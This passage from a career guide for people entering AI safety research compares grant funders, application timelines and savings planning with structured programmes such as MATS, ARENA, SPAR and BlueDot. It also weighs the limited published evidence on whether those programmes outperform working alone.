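The sole manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, a small fund launched in 2026, has a different view from Hepburn. (Corrigibility is roughly an AI system's disposition to help people correct it.) The manager expects most applications to be sales pitches and many to contain lies, so who the applicant is will often be better evidence than what they wrote. About 75% of the more than 100 applications looked unpromising on a first reading.

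Obviously AI-written text counted against applicants. The manager didn't mind applicants using a language model if the result read like a human expert's work. The MATS analysis also found that reviewers there seemed to penalise AI-written text, although the programme had no explicit rule about this.

Hepburn and this manager agree that applications are a poor way to judge people. Hepburn wants people to write better applications, while the manager looks for signs that someone cared about the subject before there was money in it. The manager admits that looking at track records favours people who are already known. Hepburn wrote before anyone could produce a fluent application in a minute, so good writing probably counts for less now than it did in 2022. A public first project, even a modest one, helps with both kinds of reviewer.

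Applying early also helps. Several people who won grants from the fund had first sent in proposals that the manager quietly turned down, then came back with much better ones.

### How AI Safety Support ran out of money

AI Safety Support ran out of money in 2023 while waiting for a decision from the LTFF. Hepburn had been talking to someone who could have funded the charity for a year. That person hesitated mainly because the LTFF still had not decided, which they took as a sign that the fund had concerns about the charity.

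A few days after announcing the closure in July, Hepburn learned that the LTFF was low on money. If the charity had been below the fund's normal bar, the fund would already have rejected it, so the delay was closer to a good sign. He could have told the donor this if he had known earlier.

Hepburn was also burnt out. He said that even with full funding he would not have wanted to be running the charity by the time it next needed money, and not wanting to apply for funding again was a core part of his decision to close it.

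Most LTFF applicants waited far less time than that. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, and a few applicants waited a very long time. The fund grew from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, but its responses did not stay reliably fast.

### Fixed rounds and rolling applications

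Hepburn later set out how he would run a fund. It would accept applications and donations over the same 90 days, so reviewers would have a fixed budget and a fixed set of applications to rank. He wanted a decision date that was "embarrassingly achievable". At the end, the fund would publish how much applicants had asked for and how much it had given out. The true funding gap would lie between the two, because not every rejected project deserves money.

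Part of his reasoning was that people misread rejections of other people's projects. A funder may turn down a project in the hope that someone will propose a better version. The person with the better version then hears about the rejection, assumes funders don't want this kind of work, and never applies.

The Long-Term Future Fund tried something close to this in early 2025. People who applied by 15 February would hear by 31 March, and most of the money would go out by the end of April. The fund gave predictable response times as one of its reasons. Urgent cases could use a faster track with a higher bar.

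Rolling applications suit people who cannot wait for a round. EA Funds, which launched the Transformative AI Fund in 2026, points out that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. Hepburn accepted that his design would not work for applicants with urgent needs and thought a separate service should handle their requests. But AI Safety Support had trouble because it didn't know when an answer would arrive or why it was late, and a rolling fund could fix that by promising each applicant a date and explaining any delay.

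### Funders open to individuals in late 2026

Older guides often refer people to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is now closing. According to the fund's *Closing the LTFF* (2026), its managers want to spend their time on other work. They will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mostly through a new platform, and the rest will go to the Transformative AI Fund.

Oliver Habryka, one of those managers, runs the platform and describes it in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Several funders read the same applications there and split the cost of projects they all like. BlueDot, which also runs AI safety courses, lists smaller and faster grants on its *Grants* page. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pays for individuals' career development.

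| Funder | What it offers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Apply any time; decision in 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 for moving into the field full-time | Apply any time |
| Coefficient Giving | Career development funding | Apply any time; aims to review within six weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund (EA Funds) | Early-stage projects, usually under $150,000 | Apply any time; no promised response time yet |
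| *Lightcone Commons* | $15–25 million expected across the whole first round | A round every three months |

The upper limits can be misleading. BlueDot has awarded 1,359 Rapid Grants totaling $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200 each. Its Career Transition Grants average about $63,000, but it has awarded only 84. BlueDot is also more likely to fund people who have taken or helped with its courses.

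A Rapid Grant can cover the applicant's time and living costs, according to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*. For the larger grants, relevant safety work is the most useful evidence, though people without any can still apply. In BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, an earlier account of the smaller programme, staff said they looked for concrete work in progress and a specific cost holding it up. Someone who has already started the kind of project Hepburn recommends is well placed to show both.

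### Savings and deadlines

*Lightcone Commons* sets each application deadline about two months before decisions, and successful applicants should get their money within a month of the decision. Second-round decisions are due around 22 January 2027, so that deadline has probably passed. On the same schedule, someone who applies in early December 2026 would hear around 22 April 2027 and might be paid in May. A few applicants may hear sooner from people who have their own budgets on the platform.

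Someone who just misses a deadline could therefore wait six months for money. At $3,000 a month, they would spend $18,000 on living costs, and their application may still be rejected. Three more months to find a job would bring the total to $27,000. People without that much in savings should probably keep their job, or go part-time, until the money arrives.

It is often better to apply first for a small, fast grant. It can pay for a few weeks of work, and the result will strengthen a larger application later. It also makes sense to apply to several funders, since their priorities and timetables differ, and to tell each one about the other applications.

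Before applying, it helps to set a date to start looking for paid work if no funding has arrived by then. If a funder misses its own deadline, it also helps to ask whether the delay is about the project or the fund's budget, and to share the answer with anyone else considering funding the work.

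## Working alone or joining a structured programme

People who join a structured programme can get teaching, feedback and sometimes money without arranging each separately. But they give up some control over what they work on, and most programmes reject most applicants.

Hepburn treated the two routes as compatible. In January 2023 his charity published aisafety.training, a list of programmes, conferences and other events with their application deadlines. According to AI Safety Support's *Announcing aisafety.training*, staff had kept the list privately for some time and used it in their free career calls. Hepburn later told readers they could get an email whenever an event was added or updated. The list has continued since the charity closed. Its newsletter has merged with a similar one, as *New weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training* explains, and AISafety.com now shows each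 programme's entry bar and its cost or stipend.

### What the programmes offer

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a machine learning bootcamp in London. SPAR is a remote, part-time programme in which mentors take on people to help with research projects. MATS is the full-time fellowship discussed earlier.

| | Working alone | BlueDot Impact | ARENA | SPAR | MATS |
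|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | The learner | No research question; the course sets the reading | Staff set exercises; participants choose a final project | The mentor | Mentor and fellow, within the mentor's agenda |
| Set order of material | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Who gives feedback | Anyone the learner can persuade | A facilitator and group, in the cohort version | Teaching assistants and a programming partner | The mentor | The mentor, for at least an hour a week, and a research manager |
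| Pay | None without a grant | None | None, but housing, food and travel are free | None | $19,200, plus housing, travel and weekday meals |
| Length | The learner decides | About six weeks part-time | Four or five weeks full-time | Three months, 5–20 hours a week | 12 weeks full-time, with a possible extension |
| Latest admission rate | Open to anyone | No figure available | 5–6% (summer 2026) | 13–33%, depending on how many projects people applied to (autumn 2025) | 5.7% (summer 2026) |

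The introductory course helps with a weakness in Hepburn's reading method, which is that someone who follows only what interests them may never come across a whole branch of the field. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* covers training methods, tests for dangerous behaviour and interpretability, mostly in units of an hour or two. It takes little time and the learner can keep a question list while reading, so it barely conflicts with Hepburn's advice.

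ARENA suits people who, like the beginner with the clipped rewards, might not notice that their setup is broken. Participants spend a week coding reinforcement learning methods with staff nearby. In summer 2026, they estimated that learning the whole curriculum unsupervised would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five at ARENA. This is an unchecked guess by people who had just enjoyed the course. One participant thought the speed mattered less than the programme having "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

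People studying alone can get part of what ARENA offers for free, because it publishes its materials and runs a Slack group for independent learners. Those who attend the programme spend five weeks without pay and have very little choice in what they do until the last week. Applicants fill in a form that takes up to 90 minutes, then do a coding test and an interview.

SPAR helps people who cannot find a good question or get feedback on their work. Its mentors usually have at least the research experience of a late PhD student or a former MATS fellow. Learners have to work on a mentor's question, but they had more than 130 projects to choose from in spring 2026. SPAR does not require research experience, and many people it accepted had none. AI Safety Camp, now part-time and online, works similarly but sets a lower bar for project leads, so some of them are learning to lead as they go.

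SPAR's *Advice for applying* encourages people to apply to many projects. In autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had an equal, independent chance, someone applying to eight would need about a 5% chance on each to reach 33%. Extra applications seem worthwhile, although the people who sent more may also have been better prepared.

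MATS offers the most help and asks for the most in return. Fellows get a mentor, a stipend and colleagues, but they choose from research agendas that mentors have already set. MATS's *Winter 2026* describes fellows developing their research direction with mentors and becoming more independent during the programme.

In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a recent mathematics and computing graduate estimates spending 35 to 40 hours on the application, including 20 to 25 on written answers for nine research groups. Eight groups rejected the application and one made an offer. The graduate thinks 24 hours would have been enough. The first stage took only about two hours, so applicants who go no further spend much less time. Thirty-five hours is also enough for one of the short projects that Nanda recommends.

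### Whether programmes do better than working alone

Nobody has published good evidence on this. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited what 17 programmes, including the five described above, had published about their results. The auditor used AI to search for the figures and checked each one against the live page.

None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison group or followed up the people it rejected. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Only AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest programmes, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. ML4Good, a bootcamp organiser that was not in the audit, released its own impact assessment in response and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

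The audit covered only published evidence, so it does not show that the programmes fail. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said that the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. The investigations may have reassured the funder, but people deciding whether to apply cannot see what they found.

Applicants need to know a programme's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Most programmes instead report where their alumni work. MATS says that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. The programme made a large difference to whether people entered the field if 25% of these alumni would have done so anyway, but very little if 70% would have, and the reported figure would be 75% in both cases.

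ARENA's figures contain a small example of this. At the end of the summer 2026 course, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but according to ARENA's report, all six had their offers before the course began. Someone who saw only the final count could easily have credited ARENA with all six.

MATS's 2024 alumni survey raises a similar doubt. Of the alumni who answered, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. The auditor thought people this motivated were the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS might be measuring how well it chooses people and reporting that as the programme's benefit.

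That is a reasonable suspicion, but willingness to work unpaid does not prove that someone could have managed without a mentor. Also, only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 68%, depending on how the others would have answered.

A newer survey, reported in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, has the same problem. Its 123 respondents chose to take part in 2025, and MATS warns that successful alumni are over-represented. They mostly credited the fellowship with giving them connections and a stronger CV, and less often with directly developing their skills. If they are right, a lone researcher may be able to learn much of what fellows learn but will have more trouble making connections and being taken seriously.

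#### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

The auditor proposed comparing near-miss applicants, who scored just below a programme's cut-off, with people who scored just above it, because the two groups should be about equally capable. Chan collected a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. The changes between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests that a gap of a few tenths at the cut-off is very weak evidence of a difference in ability.

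The auditor would check, mostly from public profiles, who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. In the full version, called a regression discontinuity design, the auditor plots outcomes against application scores and looks for a jump at the cut-off. A jump would suggest that admission itself helped, while a smooth rise would suggest that stronger applicants do better whether or not they get in. Programmes already have the scores but would need to sort out consent before using them this way.

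A single cohort is too small for this comparison. Suppose half of the near-miss applicants end up working in the field and the programme raises that share to 70%, which would be a large effect. A simple comparison would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 30 in each group, the programme would have to raise the share to about 84%. ARENA makes only about 30 offers per round, and many go to people who are not near the cut-off. The full design needs even more people because it also requires estimating how outcomes change with the score. The auditor therefore suggested combining data from several programmes.

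MATS poses a further difficulty because each mentor's group ranks its own applicants, so there is no single cut-off. Critics also pointed out that the proposal measures the effect only on the last few people admitted. Someone who had worked on ML4Good's admissions said that its courses run mainly for the best three of 15 participants. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

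The study would also be less useful to Hepburn's readers because it would compare MATS with the next best option, which for many near-miss applicants is probably a different programme. To learn anything about working alone, evaluators would have to record which applicants did so.

#### The reply from MATS

Kidd answered that MATS mainly aims to get strong people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that the fellowship does not need to be the only reason they got there. He presumed that the best applicants would already have gone somewhere better if they could. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Marius Hobbhahn said Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland thought the research agenda at his organisation, Timaeus, would probably have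 come about anyway, but more than a year later.

Critics replied that participants' opinions are weak evidence, and that an evaluator could easily check speed by comparing how long admitted applicants and those who narrowly missed out took to find their first job in the field. One critic with a background in global health suggested going further and choosing at random among the best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that every cohort matters if advanced AI is only a few years away, and that mentors, who volunteer their time, would not accept fellows they had not chosen. The auditor pointed out that studying past applicants would not change who got in or take up mentors' time.

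The critics seem right about this. Kidd has a fair case against random admission, but not against studying people MATS has already rejected. Hobbhahn's testimony is impressive, and a fellowship that helped create even a few good organisations might be worth its cost. But his testimony is much weaker evidence of what an ordinary fellow gains.

#### The missing data on people who work alone

The evidence for Hepburn's route is weaker than the evidence for structured programmes. Nobody knows how many people started a project because of his post, how many finished one, or how many later found work in the field. A programme at least has a list of the people it admitted. Most people who start independently and then give up go unnoticed, so others hear mainly about those who succeeded.

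Kidd once noted that many independent researchers with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund had gone on to join MATS. This is weak evidence in favour of structured programmes, because these researchers already had money and presumably still expected MATS to be better than continuing alone. But those who were happy working alone had no reason to apply, and some who joined may have wanted the name on their CV more than the help.

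### Too few places and jobs

Weronika Żurek, who reviewed what kinds of people the field lacks, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research fellowships in 2026. If three-quarters of them found work in AI safety, the share MATS reports for its alumni, employers would have to hire 1,500 to 1,900 people from that year. The real number is probably lower because some people complete several programmes, but it is still a lot for a small field.

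Experienced people also face competition. Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for professionals moving into AI safety, got over 700 applications for its first cohort. Jacob, one of its organisers, said they turned away some top candidates for lack of room, even after deciding to expand.

Żurek's review suggests that the field is most short of senior mentors, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can build organisations. This weakens the case for judging programmes by their placements. If an employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, a programme that helps its graduate get the job changes who does the work but not how much gets done. The same is true of an independent researcher who gets that job.

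This makes it riskier for junior people to plan on getting a job after one fellowship or one good project, though it isn't a reason for them to stay away, since senior researchers have to start somewhere. People who already know how to manage a team or run an organisation should probably look for roles that use those skills before training as junior researchers.

### Choosing a route

A good way to decide is to start a small project first and see what stops it. Whatever stops it suggests where to apply:

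- If you don't know what the field has already tried, take an introductory course.
- If you can't build or debug the experiment, work through ARENA's free materials and apply if you can't keep going alone.
- If you can't find a good question or tell whether your result means anything, try SPAR or AI Safety Camp.
- If the project is going well but you run out of time or money, apply for a grant or a full-time fellowship.

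Suppose a mathematics student can code a little and is free next summer. MATS opens applications on 17 December for a cohort that runs from 1 June to 20 August, so the dates fit. The student could spend a week of the winter holiday on a small project, describe it in the application, and put about two hours into the first stage. They should also apply to several projects in the next SPAR round.

The student has a 5.7% chance of getting into MATS and a 33% chance of getting into SPAR. If the two decisions are independent, they have a 63% chance of getting into neither, so they should plan the summer around a project they can do alone and change the plan if an offer comes.

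An employed software engineer with a family can already code but knows little about AI safety and has only evenings and weekends free. An introductory course is a good start, followed by a weekend project and then SPAR at the lower end of its range of hours. ARENA would take five weeks of leave or lost pay, which is hard to justify unless a gap in machine learning knowledge keeps stopping the work. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities work 20 hours a week, but the engineer should not count on this.

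The engineer should also apply directly for engineering jobs at AI safety organisations. Lateral Workshop's organisers interviewed nearly everyone who could clearly explain the field's priorities, and they wanted to hear about time taken off for self-study. Some reading and a finished project may therefore help even when the people choosing between applicants mainly want experience.

Applicants rejected by MATS should first look at which stage they reached. About 90% of applicants passed the first stage in summer 2026, so anyone rejected there has reason to check for a serious gap or a badly written application form. Those who reached the final stage have much less reason to return to an introductory course, even if MATS recommends one in the rejection email.

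That applicant has probably already written several research proposals. They should turn the one that still interests them most into a small project and ask for feedback on it. They can reapply in the next round, as about a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had done. In the meantime, they can apply to SPAR and for a small grant. If the project stalls twice for the same reason, they should look for a programme that helps with that problem, even if it is less prestigious than MATS.
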